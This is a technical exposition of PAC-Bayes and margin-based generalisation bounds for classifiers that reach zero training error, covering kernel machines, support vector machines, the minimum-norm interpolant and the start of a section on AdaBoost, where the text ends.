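# PAC-Bayes margin guarantees for learners that fit their training data exactly

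## Zero training error, margins and PAC-Bayes bounds

A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A learning algorithm, or learner, picks a classifier after looking at labelled examples. Statistical learning theory studies how often the chosen classifier will err on examples that weren't used to choose it. PAC-Bayes, a branch of that theory, gives upper bounds on this error. The name combines "probably approximately correct", the standard term for a guarantee that holds with high probability, with the Bayesian practice of starting from a probability distribution over hypotheses (here, classifiers). In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) proved early results that hold for any such starting distribution on any set of classifiers.

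Kernel machines (linear classifiers that work on transformed inputs), boosted votes (weighted votes over many simple rules) and large neural networks often reach zero training error, meaning that they label every training example correctly, and still predict well on new data. Statisticians long expected such learners to predict poorly. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) quotes a popular textbook's warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". By 2017, Belkin notes, the machine learning researcher Ruslan Salakhutdinov was advising practitioners to build a very big system and make sure that it reached zero training error.

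Zero training error does not by itself guarantee low error on new data. A spam filter that stores its training set and labels every other email "not spam" has zero training error, but it has learned nothing about how to classify new emails. A guarantee must therefore also depend on something else, and the candidates here are the margin and the prior probability of the classifiers that fit the training data.

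Every bound below assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Langford (2005) stresses in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that this is the model's only unverifiable assumption. A classifier's true error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from that distribution.

### Two ways of fitting the data

An interpolating learner outputs a classifier that makes no errors on its training set. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) uses a strict definition that requires zero training error on every possible sample, with probability one if the learner is randomised. Only the predicted labels matter, so if the labels are +1 and −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of a real-valued function f, then f(x) = 0.3 and f(x) = 7 fit a positive example equally well.

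Many authors, Belkin among them, use the word for a stronger condition, the exact fit f(x_i) = y_i at every training point. An exact fit of ±1 labels always gives zero classification error, and the converse fails. The standard example of an exact fit is the minimum-norm interpolant of a kernel machine. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs and comes with a space of functions that has its own norm, roughly a measure of roughness. Among all functions in that space that pass through the labels exactly, the one with the smallest norm is

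f(x) = K_xX K_XX⁻¹ Y,

where K_XX holds the similarities among training inputs, K_xX those between x and the training inputs, and Y the labels. Bernstein, Farhang and Yue (2021), in *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine*, recall an objection to this recipe: the targets ±1 are arbitrary, since any real targets with the right signs would classify the training set just as well.

### The margin and its scale

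A linear classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the inner product of a weight vector w and an input x (for a kernel machine, a transformed input). The raw score y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right, and it is tempting to read its size as confidence. But multiplying w by 100 multiplies every score by 100 and changes no prediction. The margin removes the scale:

γ(x, y) = y⟨w, x⟩ / (‖w‖ ‖x‖).

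The margin lies between −1 and 1. If x has margin γ > 0, rotating w by less than arcsin γ cannot flip the prediction at x. For example, a prediction with margin 0.1 stays the same under any rotation of up to 5.7 degrees. The margin loss at level γ is the fraction of training points whose margin is at most γ, so it is zero when every point has a margin above γ.

The margin should be divided by the length of x as well as the length of w, but support vector machines, the best-known margin maximisers, divide only by ‖w‖. In *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*, Herbrich and Graepel showed that their bound supports using these machines only when all transformed inputs have equal length. On two small data sets, with 100 random splits of each, normalising the inputs lowered the test error at almost every setting they tried.

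When a learner fits its training data exactly, every training point has y_i f(x_i) = 1, so with inputs of unit length every margin equals 1/‖f‖, and a smaller norm means a larger margin. Other models need other scales. In a weighted vote, the weights sum to one, and the margin is the total weight of the correct voters minus that of the incorrect ones. In a network with L layers of rectified linear units and no offsets, multiplying every weight by σ multiplies the output by σ^L, so Bernstein and colleagues divide the raw margin by σ^L.

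### The PAC-Bayes theorem

PAC-Bayes works with probability distributions over classifiers. The prior P is one that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. It need not be true, or even a sincere belief; a poor prior weakens the bound without invalidating it. The posterior Q is any distribution picked afterwards, in any way at all. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

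KL(Q‖P) = E_{h∼Q} ln( Q(h)/P(h) ).

If Q puts all its probability on one classifier c with prior probability P(c), the divergence is ln(1/P(c)). In a family with continuous weights, any single classifier typically has prior probability zero, so the divergence is infinite. The theorem therefore concerns the Gibbs classifier, which draws a new h at random from Q for each prediction. Its average error on the training set is ê(Q), and its true error is e(Q).

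For two error rates q and p, the binary KL divergence is

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

The theorem, in the form that Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved for n ≥ 8, states that with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the training set, for all posteriors Q at once,

kl( ê(Q) ‖ e(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

Because the bound holds for all posteriors at once, a learner can search freely for a good Q, and the bound still applies to whichever Q it finds.

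Maurer's proof starts with a single classifier h, fixed in advance. Its training error ê(h) is an average of n independent outcomes with mean e(h), and Maurer shows that the expectation of exp(n·kl(ê(h)‖e(h))) over training sets is at most 2√n for any value of e(h). Since P does not depend on the data, the same bound holds after averaging over h drawn from P. Replacing P with a data-dependent Q reweights each classifier by Q(h)/P(h), and the average logarithm of this factor under Q is KL(Q‖P). By convexity, the expectation of exp(n·kl(ê(Q)‖e(Q)) − KL(Q‖P)) is then also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, this exponential exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the theorem. The theorem holds for all posteriors simultaneously because the argument also applies to the worst Q for each training set.

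According to *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023), Langford and Seeger's 2001 bound had n in the logarithmic term where Maurer's has 2√n. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Maurer's term is 8.3, about 4 less than the earlier one. Both figures are small compared with the KL divergences that arise in practice. If the learner ignores the data and keeps Q = P, the KL term is zero and the theorem matches a standard bound for a held-out test set except for an extra ln(2√n)/n, as *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) notes.

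### What zero training error buys

Let B stand for the right-hand side of the theorem. If the posterior contains only classifiers with no training error, then ê(Q) = 0, the first term of the binary divergence disappears, and

kl(0‖e(Q)) = ln( 1/(1−e(Q)) ) ≤ B.

Solving for the true error gives

e(Q) ≤ 1 − exp( −[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n ) ≤ B.

For a fixed KL divergence this falls like 1/n, up to the logarithm. With training errors the rate is worse. The inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ (p−q)²/(2p), valid for q < p, turns the theorem into

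e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √(2 ê(Q) B) + 2B,

and the middle term shrinks only like 1/√n. It vanishes when ê(Q) = 0.

If n = 10,000, KL = 500 and δ = 0.05, then B = 508.3/10,000 ≈ 0.051. With zero training error, the true error is at most 5.0%. With 10% training error, solving kl(0.1‖p) = 0.051 numerically gives a bound of 22%, which is 12 percentage points above the training error. If n rises to 40,000 and KL stays at 500, the bound for zero training error drops to 1.3%, about a quarter of its former value. The gap between the bound and the 10% training error only halves, to about 5.5 points.

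A classifier with true error p makes no mistakes on n independent examples with probability (1−p)^n, which is about e^(−513) for p = 5% and n = 10,000. Even among e^500 such classifiers fixed in advance, we would not expect any to fit all the examples. Error counts fluctuate far more when the error rate is away from zero, and Langford attributes the gap between the rates for zero and nonzero training error to this difference in binomial variance.

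Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p−q)², is often used to simplify the bound to e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √(B/2), one of several explicit consequences of the theorem in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021). This simplification loses the advantage of zero training error. For the error-free learner above, it gives 16%, while exact inversion gives 5%, so interpolating learners need the binary kl form.

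Zero training error is the most favourable value the left side of the theorem can take, so the remaining difficulty is keeping the KL term small. For two balanced classes, a bound of 50% is vacuous because guessing does as well. To stay below 50%, the KL divergence must be less than about n ln 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) for n examples, or roughly 6,900 nats for 10,000 examples.

### The prior probability of fitting the data

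How small can the KL term be for an interpolating learner? The version space V is the set of all classifiers in the class that make no training error. The natural posterior on it is the prior conditioned on V: discard every classifier that errs on the training set and rescale the rest. On V this multiplies each prior weight by 1/P(V), so the ratio Q(h)/P(h) is the same constant for every surviving classifier, and

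KL(Q‖P) = ln( 1/P(V) ).

No other posterior on V does better. For any Q supported on V, the divergence splits into KL(Q‖P(·|V)) + ln(1/P(V)), and the first part is never negative. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) reaches the same optimum for regression as the limit of a Bayesian posterior when the assumed noise goes to zero, with the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels under the prior, in the role of P(V). Substituting into the zero-error bound yields

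e(Q) ≤ 1 − ( δ P(V) / (2√n) )^(1/n).

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, describe this posterior as the outcome of "guess and check", which draws classifiers from the prior one after another and keeps the first that fits all the training data. This takes about 1/P(V) guesses on average, and the KL divergence, ln(1/P(V)), is the logarithm of that number. The procedure would be far too slow for any realistic problem. A KL divergence of 500 means P(V) ≈ 10^(−217), yet the 5% guarantee still holds with 10,000 examples, because the fraction of bad classifiers that fit them all can be even smaller than P(V).

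The other extreme is a prior that makes all 2^n labellings of the training inputs equally likely. Then P(V) = 2^(−n), the divergence is n ln 2, and the bound is just above 50% for every n, so it guarantees nothing, as it should. Bernstein and colleagues describe ln(1/P(V)) as the degree of surprise at the data once the kernel is fixed, and the bound is useful when this surprise is small enough.

The same calculation works for any part of the version space. Herbrich and Graepel start from a theorem of McAllester's for an arbitrary set W of consistent classifiers, in which the complexity term is ln(1/P(W)). If every training point has margin at least γ, then all weight vectors within an angle of arcsin γ of w also classify the training set correctly. These vectors form a cap on the sphere of directions, and one can compute the cap's prior probability. This probability is a lower bound on P(V),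 and it increases with the margin. The bound may be loose because the version space can extend far beyond the cap, and Herbrich and Graepel judged the classical margin "too coarse a measure" of the volume that controls the error.

### From a random classifier to a fixed one

The theorem bounds the average true error over V. If that average is at most 5%, then at most a tenth of V, by prior weight, can have a true error of 50% or more, but the deployed classifier could still be in that tenth. Turning a bound on the Gibbs classifier into one on a single deterministic classifier is called derandomisation.

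The oldest method replaces the random draw with the majority vote, which outputs the label that most of the posterior's weight favours. Its true error is at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier. To prove it, fix an example (x, y). If the vote is wrong there, then at least half of the weight of Q lies on classifiers that are wrong there, counting a tie as an error, so the Gibbs classifier errs on that example with probability at least 1/2. Twice that probability is at least 1, the error of the vote. If the vote is right, its error is 0 and there is nothing to prove. Averaging over examples gives

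e(vote) ≤ 2 e(Q).

The interpolating learner with a 5% Gibbs bound therefore gets a 10% bound for its majority vote.

The factor of two can make the bound very loose. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) gives an extreme case in which 50.1% of the voters are right on every example, though not the same voters each time. The majority vote never errs and the Gibbs classifier errs 49.9% of the time, but the lemma guarantees only that the vote's error is at most 99.8%. The lemma does not account for whether the voters make their mistakes on the same examples. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) reviews alternative bounds that do, including one equal to four times the probability that two independently drawn voters both err on the same example.

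They also build on disintegrated bounds, which cover one classifier drawn once from Q and then kept. These bounds replace the KL divergence with ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for the classifier drawn. When Q is the prior conditioned on the version space V, the ratio Q(h)/P(h) is 1/P(V) for every h in V, so a single random interpolator gets the same numerical guarantee as the average. Neither this result nor the vote lemma applies directly to a particular classifier that an optimiser returns, such as the minimum-norm interpolant. To cover such a classifier, one must show that it agrees with the vote of some posterior, or that its margin is wide enough that random perturbations of its weights do not change its predictions.

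Herbrich and Graepel, and later Langford, use the margin to keep the KL term small, so a large margin at zero training error is the easiest case to certify. Belkin objects that such bounds give no useful guarantee once labels are noisy, because the true error cannot fall below the noise level while the training error is zero. Bernstein et al. and Buzaglo et al. bound the total prior probability of all consistent classifiers rather than relying on the margin of one.

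## The case for margin guarantees: kernel machines

The transformed inputs of a kernel machine can have millions of dimensions, or infinitely many, so a useful bound cannot grow with the number of dimensions. Langford and Shawe-Taylor gave such a bound in *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002). From any linear classifier with a large margin, they built a Gibbs classifier with a small training error and a KL divergence that depends only on the margin.

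### From a margin to a posterior

Let w be the learner's weight vector, rescaled to length 1, and suppose every input has length at most 1. Suppose also that every training point (x, y) satisfies y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ γ for some γ > 0. The learner may have found w by any method, because the PAC-Bayes theorem holds for all posteriors at once.

Under the prior P, the coordinates of the weight vector ŵ are independent standard normal variables. Langford and Shawe-Taylor prove that, up to the choice of variance, this is the only prior that has independent coordinates and favours no direction. The variance does not matter because rescaling ŵ changes no prediction. The symmetry is essential because the analyst must fix P before seeing the data, but can then rotate the coordinate axes so that one points along w without changing P.

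The posterior Q copies P in every direction perpendicular to w. Along w it uses only the upper tail of the normal distribution: the component of ŵ in that direction is a standard normal variable conditioned on being at least μ, where μ > 0 is a threshold that the analyst can choose. Write T(μ) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds μ. Since the components are independent, the KL divergence is a sum over directions. Every perpendicular direction contributes zero, because Q and P agree there. Along w, conditioning multiplies the density by 1/T(μ) wherever Q has any weight, so

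KL(Q‖P) = ln( 1/T(μ) ).

Extra dimensions would add only zeros to this sum. The formula has the same form as ln(1/P(V)), where V is the version space, but Q conditions the prior on the half-space of weight vectors with ⟨ŵ, w⟩ ≥ μ instead of on V.

The classifiers in this half-space can make training errors, so the next step is to bound how many. Split an input x into its component x_∥ = ⟨w, x⟩ along w and a remainder of length x_⊥ perpendicular to w. The score of the random classifier on x is

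ŵ_∥ x_∥ + ŵ_⊥ x_⊥,

where ŵ_∥ is at least μ and ŵ_⊥, the component of ŵ along the remainder of x, is a standard normal variable. On a training point with margin γ, the first product pushes the score towards the correct label by at least μγ. The second product is random noise with standard deviation at most 1. The noise overturns the prediction with probability at most T(μγ). (The argument needs w to classify x correctly, which an interpolating learner's w does at every training point.) Choosing μ = z/γ therefore gives a Gibbs classifier with training error at most T(z), and T(3) is 0.135%.

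In high dimensions, the random classifiers are nearly orthogonal to w. With γ = 0.25 and z = 3, the threshold μ is 12. In a million dimensions, a typical ŵ has length about 1,000, so its angle to w is about 89.3 degrees. It still labels nearly all the training points correctly, because the part of x that could cause an error lies along a single direction, and the component of ŵ in that direction is seldom larger than 3.

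The deployed classifier is w, not a random draw from Q. Langford and Shawe-Taylor prove that w is the majority vote of Q. Under Q, any ŵ is as likely as the same vector with the sign of ŵ_⊥ reversed. The scores of these two vectors on x add up to 2ŵ_∥x_∥, which has the same sign as ⟨w, x⟩ because ŵ_∥ is positive, so at least one of the two agrees with w. So on every input, at least half of Q agrees with w, and weight vectors close to w make this a strict majority. By the usual lemma on majority votes, the true error of w is then at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier.

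### The numbers

For large μ, ln(1/T(μ)) is close to μ²/2 + ln(μ√(2π)). Langford and Shawe-Taylor set z = 3, treat the resulting training error as zero and obtain the approximate bound

e(Q) ≤ [ 9/(2γ²) + ln(3√(2π)/γ) + ln((n+1)/δ) ] / n.

The table evaluates it for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Margin γ | KL divergence (nats) | Bound for the Gibbs classifier | Bound for w, after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
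| 0.25 | 75 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.10 | 454 | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.05 | 1,805 | 18% | 36% |
| 0.02 | 11,256 | vacuous (113%) | vacuous |

The bound grows with 1/γ², so halving the margin roughly quadruples it. The approximation is slightly too low at large margins. Restoring the training error of 0.135% and solving the binary KL inequality numerically raises the bound from 0.9% to 1.3%. The same calculation gives 17% at γ = 0.05, slightly lower than the table's value, and 68% at γ = 0.02, which is still worse than guessing.

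Langford and Shawe-Taylor's own example uses much smaller samples. With γ = 0.25, the bound for the Gibbs classifier falls below 100% at around 100 examples and below 50% at around 200. Doubling the bound to cover w itself increases the number of examples needed. With δ = 0.05, the approximate bound on w drops below 50% at about 340 examples. Earlier bounds of the same type had constants that were about 1,000 or unstated, and gave no useful guarantee at such sample sizes.

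A variant of the proof avoids doubling the bound. It chooses the threshold so that random noise rarely moves a score by more than γ/2. The PAC-Bayes theorem then bounds the probability that the random classifier has a margin below γ/2 on a fresh example. When its margin is above γ/2, w almost always predicts the same label, because the noise is rarely large enough to change it. Halving the allowed noise multiplies the main part of the KL divergence by four, to 18/γ². For an interpolating learner whose points all have margin γ, this is worse than doubling the original bound, which raises that term only to 9/γ². The variant is better when many training points violate the margin, because doubling the bound also doubles the margin loss. With a margin loss of 10%, the doubled bound can never fall below 20%.

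### Why a ball of consistent classifiers costs too much

Herbrich and Graepel had made a more literal use of the margin two years earlier, by charging for the cap of error-free directions around w. They assume that some linear classifier labels every possible example correctly, and they put a uniform prior on directions. Since w is the majority vote of the cap, they obtain

e(w) ≤ (2/n) · [ d ln( 1/(1 − √(1−γ²)) ) + 2 ln n + ln(1/δ) + 2 ],

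where γ is the margin after normalising both w and the inputs, and d is the smaller of n and the dimension of the space. The dimension enters because a cap of fixed angle fills a share of the sphere that shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. It never counts for more than n because n training points span at most n dimensions.

This bound works well in low dimension because it depends on the margin only through a logarithm. With 5 dimensions, 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a margin of 0.02, it bounds the error at 1.3%, while Langford and Shawe-Taylor's bound is vacuous.

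The opposite happens with a radial kernel such as the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x−x′‖²/(2s²)), whose feature space has infinitely many dimensions. Here d = n, so the factor n cancels and the first term is 2 ln(1/(1−√(1−γ²))) regardless of the number of training examples. The first term is below 100% only for margins above about 0.92 (Herbrich and Graepel give 0.91), and below 50% only for margins above about 0.975.

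No Gaussian kernel machine can reach such a margin on training data that contain both classes. Transformed inputs all have length 1 and any two have a positive inner product, so the distance between any two is less than √2. If w has margin γ on a positive and a negative input, its scores on them differ by at least 2γ, and that difference cannot exceed the distance between them. The margin is therefore below √2/2 (about 0.71), and the bound is vacuous for every such training set.

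Herbrich and Graepel count only weight vectors that make no training errors. Langford and Shawe-Taylor tolerate an error rate of about one in a thousand, which lets them condition on a half-space whose prior probability stays the same as the dimension rises.

The comparison does not undermine Herbrich and Graepel's advice to normalise the inputs. The exact training error in Langford and Shawe-Taylor's construction depends on the ratio x_∥/x_⊥, and hence only on the angle between x and w, so stretching an input does not change it. Herbrich and Graepel used only two data sets, thyroid and sonar, with 140 and 124 training examples, and varied only the degree p of the polynomial kernel (⟨x, x′⟩ + 1)^p, so their experiment supports normalising more than it supports any particular bound.

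### How fast the error falls as data accumulate

With z fixed at 3, the Gibbs classifier keeps a training error of up to 0.135% however large n becomes, so the bound cannot go to zero. A larger z reduces the training error and increases the KL divergence. Since T(z) ≤ e^(−z²/2), choosing z = √(2 ln(γ²n)) brings the training error down to 1/(γ²n), and the KL divergence is then about ln(γ²n)/γ². Both contributions to the bound now shrink together, and the true error of w is at most a constant times

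ln(γ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(n/δ)/n.

For γ = 0.25 and n = 10,000, this recipe gives z ≈ 3.6, so 3 was already close to the best choice.

In 2003 McAllester solved the trade-off explicitly for every value of the margin loss L. Up to a constant factor, the excess of the true error over L in that bound is

√( L ln n/(γ²n) ) + ln n/(γ²n) + √( (ln n + ln(1/δ))/n ).

At L = 0 the first term vanishes, but the last term shrinks only like 1/√n. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) point out in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* that this term dominates unless γ is smaller than about (ln n/n)^(1/4), which is 0.17 for 10,000 examples. The bound therefore doesn't give the fast rate for an interpolating learner with a larger margin. Langford and Shawe-Taylor's PAC-Bayes bound, which keeps the binary KL divergence, does give the fast rate at zero margin loss, so the limitation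 isn't inherent to PAC-Bayes.

Grønlund and colleagues removed the slow term. At zero margin loss their bound is a constant times (ln n/γ² + ln(1/δ))/n. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) then replaced ln n with ln(eγ²n). The difference is noticeable only when γ is not much larger than 1/√n. With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.05, the logarithm falls from 9.2 to 4.2. The newer bound also covers a positive margin loss L, where the leading term is √(L ln(e/L)/(γ²n)). It matches a lower bound over the whole range of L, γ and n.

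The lower bound at zero margin loss comes from a construction that Grønlund and colleagues use to show that the logarithm is necessary. The construction has cn/ln n inputs, for a suitable constant c, all labelled +1. Each input has two non-zero coordinates, both equal to 1/√2. All inputs share one of these coordinates, and no other input uses the second. By the coupon-collector argument, a sample of n examples probably misses at least 1/γ² of the inputs.

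Now consider a weight vector w that puts weight √2γ on the shared coordinate and a negative weight of slightly larger magnitude on the private coordinates of a quarter of these missing inputs. For small γ, w has length below 1. It classifies every training point correctly with y⟨w, x⟩ = γ and misclassifies every input in that quarter. Its true error is about 1/(4γ²) divided by the number of inputs, which is proportional to ln n/(γ²n).

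A bound that holds for all large-margin classifiers at once cannot improve on ln(γ²n)/(γ²n) by more than a constant factor. When the margin loss is zero, Langford and Shawe-Taylor's argument gives a bound of this order.

In this rate, 1/γ² takes the place of the dimension. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, by Kontorovich and Larsen, studies guarantees that hold for all linear classifiers simultaneously, without any condition on the margin. In d dimensions (d ≥ 2), a linear classifier with an offset that fits all n examples can still have a true error of order d ln(n/d)/n. Substituting 1/γ² for d gives ln(γ²n)/(γ²n), so a margin of 0.1 has the same effect on the rate as working in 100 dimensions, however many dimensions the kernel uses.

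### Random rounding and PAC-Bayes

Larsen and Schalburg's proof replaces the infinitely many possible weight vectors with a finite set. Like the proof by Grønlund and colleagues, it uses neither a prior nor a KL divergence.

1. Draw a random matrix A that maps the original space into k dimensions. Its entries are independent normal variables with variance 1/k.
2. Map w to Aw, and round each coordinate of Aw at random to a neighbouring point on a grid with spacing proportional to 1/√k. The rounding is fair, in that its average equals the original value.
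3. Count the grid points that can occur. Apart from rare cases in which the rounded vector is too long, there are at most e^(ck) of them, for some constant c.
4. For every grid point, compare the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most γ/2 with the corresponding probability on fresh examples. A union bound over the grid, which adds up the failure probabilities, costs ln(e^(ck)) = ck.
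5. Transfer the result back to w. Projection and rounding move the score of an input by more than γ/2 with probability at most about e^(−γ²k/c′), for another constant c′.

Both kinds of proof replace w by a random classifier that agrees with it except with some probability ε on inputs where w has margin γ. Each bound then has a complexity term that depends on the number of possible replacements or on their prior probability. For random rounding, ε ≈ e^(−γ²k/c′) means k ≈ c′ ln(1/ε)/γ². For the Gaussian posterior, the KL divergence is about ln(1/ε)/γ². With ε = 1/(γ²n), both complexity terms are proportional to ln(γ²n)/γ². Both proofs go back to a 1998 analysis of boosted votes by Schapire and colleagues. Grønlund and colleagues follow its framework, and Langford and Shawe-Taylor describe the proof of their variant without doubling as "strongly related" to it.

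Larsen and Schalburg improve most on the earlier rounding proof when the margin loss is positive. The earlier proof adds up all the errors that rounding introduces on the training set and on fresh examples. Larsen and Schalburg observe that rounding changes the two error rates in nearly the same way, so most of the change cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. They bound the remainder separately, which allows a smaller k.

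The rounding proofs settle the rate, but their constants are so large that a practitioner who wants a numerical guarantee for a particular kernel machine needs the PAC-Bayes bound. Grønlund and colleagues' proof uses k = 240 ln n/γ² dimensions, which is about 35,000 for γ = 0.25 and n = 10,000. At zero margin loss, the union bound in their proof contributes about 8 ln(2^(9k)/δ)/n, or 176 at these values, and any error bound above 1 is vacuous. For the same classifier, the PAC-Bayes bound with a Gaussian posterior gives an error of at most a few per cent.

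### The maximum-margin classifier itself

The bad classifier in the lower bound has negative weights on exactly the inputs that the sample missed, and no sensible learner would choose it. A hard-margin support vector machine outputs the separator with the largest margin, and its weight vector is a sum of training inputs multiplied by their labels, with non-negative coefficients. On this data set all such sums are positive on the shared coordinate, so the machine also classifies the missing inputs correctly. The logarithm might therefore be avoidable for this learner.

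Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, gave a bound without it. With r the length of the longest training input, their bound on the true error of the support vector machine is a constant times

( r²/γ² + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

No learner can do much better, because for any learner some distribution in d dimensions forces an error of order min(d, 1/γ²)/n. The proof of the guarantee uses the fact that a few training points determine the separator. At most r²/γ² training points are essential, meaning that dropping any one of them changes the separator.

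That count is wrong as stated. A counterexample has two positive inputs, at (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1), and a negative one at (0, −1). The margin is 1 and r² is 1.01, so the assertion allows at most one essential point. But dropping either positive input tilts the separator, so at least two points are essential.

The bound itself survives. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, prove it for separators without an offset by a route that does not use the count of support vectors, with an explicit constant:

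e(w) ≤ 648 · ( r²/γ² + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The proof starts from n + ℓ examples. The machine trains on n of them and sets ℓ aside. The average of the ℓ-th power of the true error is the probability that the separator misclassifies all ℓ examples set aside. Since the order of the examples doesn't matter, this probability equals the expected fraction of ℓ-element subsets in which a separator trained on the other n examples misclassifies every example.

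The main theorem limits how many such subsets there can be. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and each separator, scaled so that its training points score at least 1, has squared length at most κ. Then there are at most e^(8κ+2ℓ) such subsets. For any two different subsets, some example scores at least 1 under one separator and at most 0 under the other, and there cannot be many short weight vectors that all disagree with one another in this way. Since there are at least (n/ℓ)^ℓ subsets in total, the probability that the error exceeds e³ℓ/n is at most e^(8κ−ℓ), and setting ℓ slightly above 8κ + ln(1/δ) makes it smaller than δ. A separate, easier step handles test inputs longer than any training input. Since κ can be as small as r²/γ², the bound contains no logarithm of n.

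The constant is too large for the result to replace the PAC-Bayes bound in practice. For γ = 0.25, r = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it gives a bound of 123%, compared with 1.8% from Langford and Shawe-Taylor's approximation. The Gaussian argument gives roughly 2 ln(γ²n)/(γ²n) for w, so the logarithm would have to exceed 300 before the bound with the constant 648 became smaller. Even so, the theorem shows that a learner's preference for large margins improves the guarantee in a way that a bound over all large-margin classifiers cannot capture.

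### The margin of an exact fit

Many kernel methods return the minimum-norm interpolant f(x) = K_xX K⁻¹ Y, where K = K_XX, instead of maximising the margin. All the bounds above also apply to this classifier, and its margin has a closed form.

In the kernel's function space the squared norm of a combination Σ a_i k(x_i, ·) is aᵀKa. The interpolant has coefficients a = K⁻¹Y, so

‖f‖² = (K⁻¹Y)ᵀ K (K⁻¹Y) = Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y.

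Since every margin of an exact fit is 1/‖f‖ when the transformed inputs have length 1, meaning k(x, x) = 1, it follows that

1/(γ²n) = Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y / n.

If the inputs have different lengths, let r be the longest, so that r² is the largest value of k(x_i, x_i). For the smallest normalised margin, the right-hand side is then multiplied by r². Hanneke and Kontorovich's 2026 paper likewise states that the support vector machine's margin is the reciprocal of its norm when every training point must score at least 1. The interpolant also meets those constraints, since all its scores equal 1, so its norm is at least as large as the machine's and its margin is at most as large. The two classifiers are the same when the machine's scores on the training points all equal 1.

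The quantity YᵀK⁻¹Y/n is easy to compute from the training data, and it decides whether the margin bound is useful. Substituting it into Langford and Shawe-Taylor's approximation, with the factor of two, gives

e(f) ≤ 9 · YᵀK⁻¹Y/n + (2/n) · [ ln(3√(2π) ‖f‖) + ln((n+1)/δ) ].

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 this is below 50% when YᵀK⁻¹Y is below about 550, which corresponds to a margin above 0.043.

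Two artificial kernels show the range of the bound. The first is so narrow that each training input resembles only itself. Then K is the identity matrix, YᵀK⁻¹Y = n, and the margin is 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. The bound is 900% before the smaller terms are added, so it guarantees nothing, as it should for a learner that has only memorised its data.

Suppose instead that the examples fall into two equal classes, and that two different inputs have similarity 0.01 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. Then Y is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 0.99 + 0.01 · 5,000 ≈ 51, so YᵀK⁻¹Y ≈ 10,000/51 ≈ 196. The margin is 0.071 and the bound on the interpolant is about 18%. Even a similarity this small is enough for a guarantee when 5,000 examples in each class share it.

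The general case lies between these two. If K has eigenvectors v_j of length 1 with eigenvalues λ_j, then

YᵀK⁻¹Y = Σ_j (v_jᵀY)²/λ_j,

which is small when the labels line up with the directions of large eigenvalue and large when they need the small ones. Randomly flipped labels need the small ones, which is why noise makes the norm grow.

The analyst has to fix the kernel before seeing the labels, because the kernel determines the prior. Under P, the scores ⟨ŵ, x⟩ are a Gaussian process, a family of jointly normal variables with covariance k(x, x′). The analyst can still choose from a list of kernels fixed in advance, with little effect on the bound. For 100 candidate widths of a Gaussian kernel, the analyst applies the bound to each with δ/100 in place of δ, which adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the numerator. Divided by 10,000 examples and doubled, this is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

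## The case for margin guarantees: boosting

A weighted vote is also a linear classifier. Its inputs are the predictions of many simple rules, called base classifiers, and its weights are the rules' shares of the vote. Boosting builds such a vote one rule at a time. Freund and Schapire published AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, in 1997. Its base classifiers are often decision trees, which label an input by applying a series of tests to it, or stumps, which apply only one.

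### How AdaBoost reaches zero training error

AdaBoost keeps a weight on every training example and runs as follows.

1. Give each of the n examples the weight 1/n.
2. In round t, let the base learner pick a classifier h_t. Its error ε_t is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give h_t the voting weight α_t = ½ ln((1−ε_t)/ε_t), which is larger for more accurate classifiers.
4. Multiply the weight of each example that h_t gets right by e^(−α_t) and of each one it gets wrong by e^(α_t). Rescale the weights to sum to one and return to step 2.

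After T rounds the algorithm predicts the sign of F(x) = Σ α_t h_t(x). Let Z_t be the sum of the example weights just before rescaling in round t. Multiplying out the updates shows that the average of exp(−y_i F(x_i)) over the training set equals the product Z_1 ⋯ Z_T. The exponential is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the training error is at most this product. With α_t set as in step 3, Z_t = 2√(ε_t(1−ε_t)).

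Suppose that every base classifier beats random guessing by an edge of at least ρ, so that ε_t ≤ ½ − ρ. Then Z_t ≤ √(1−4ρ²) ≤ e^(−2ρ²), and

training error ≤ e^(−2ρ²T).

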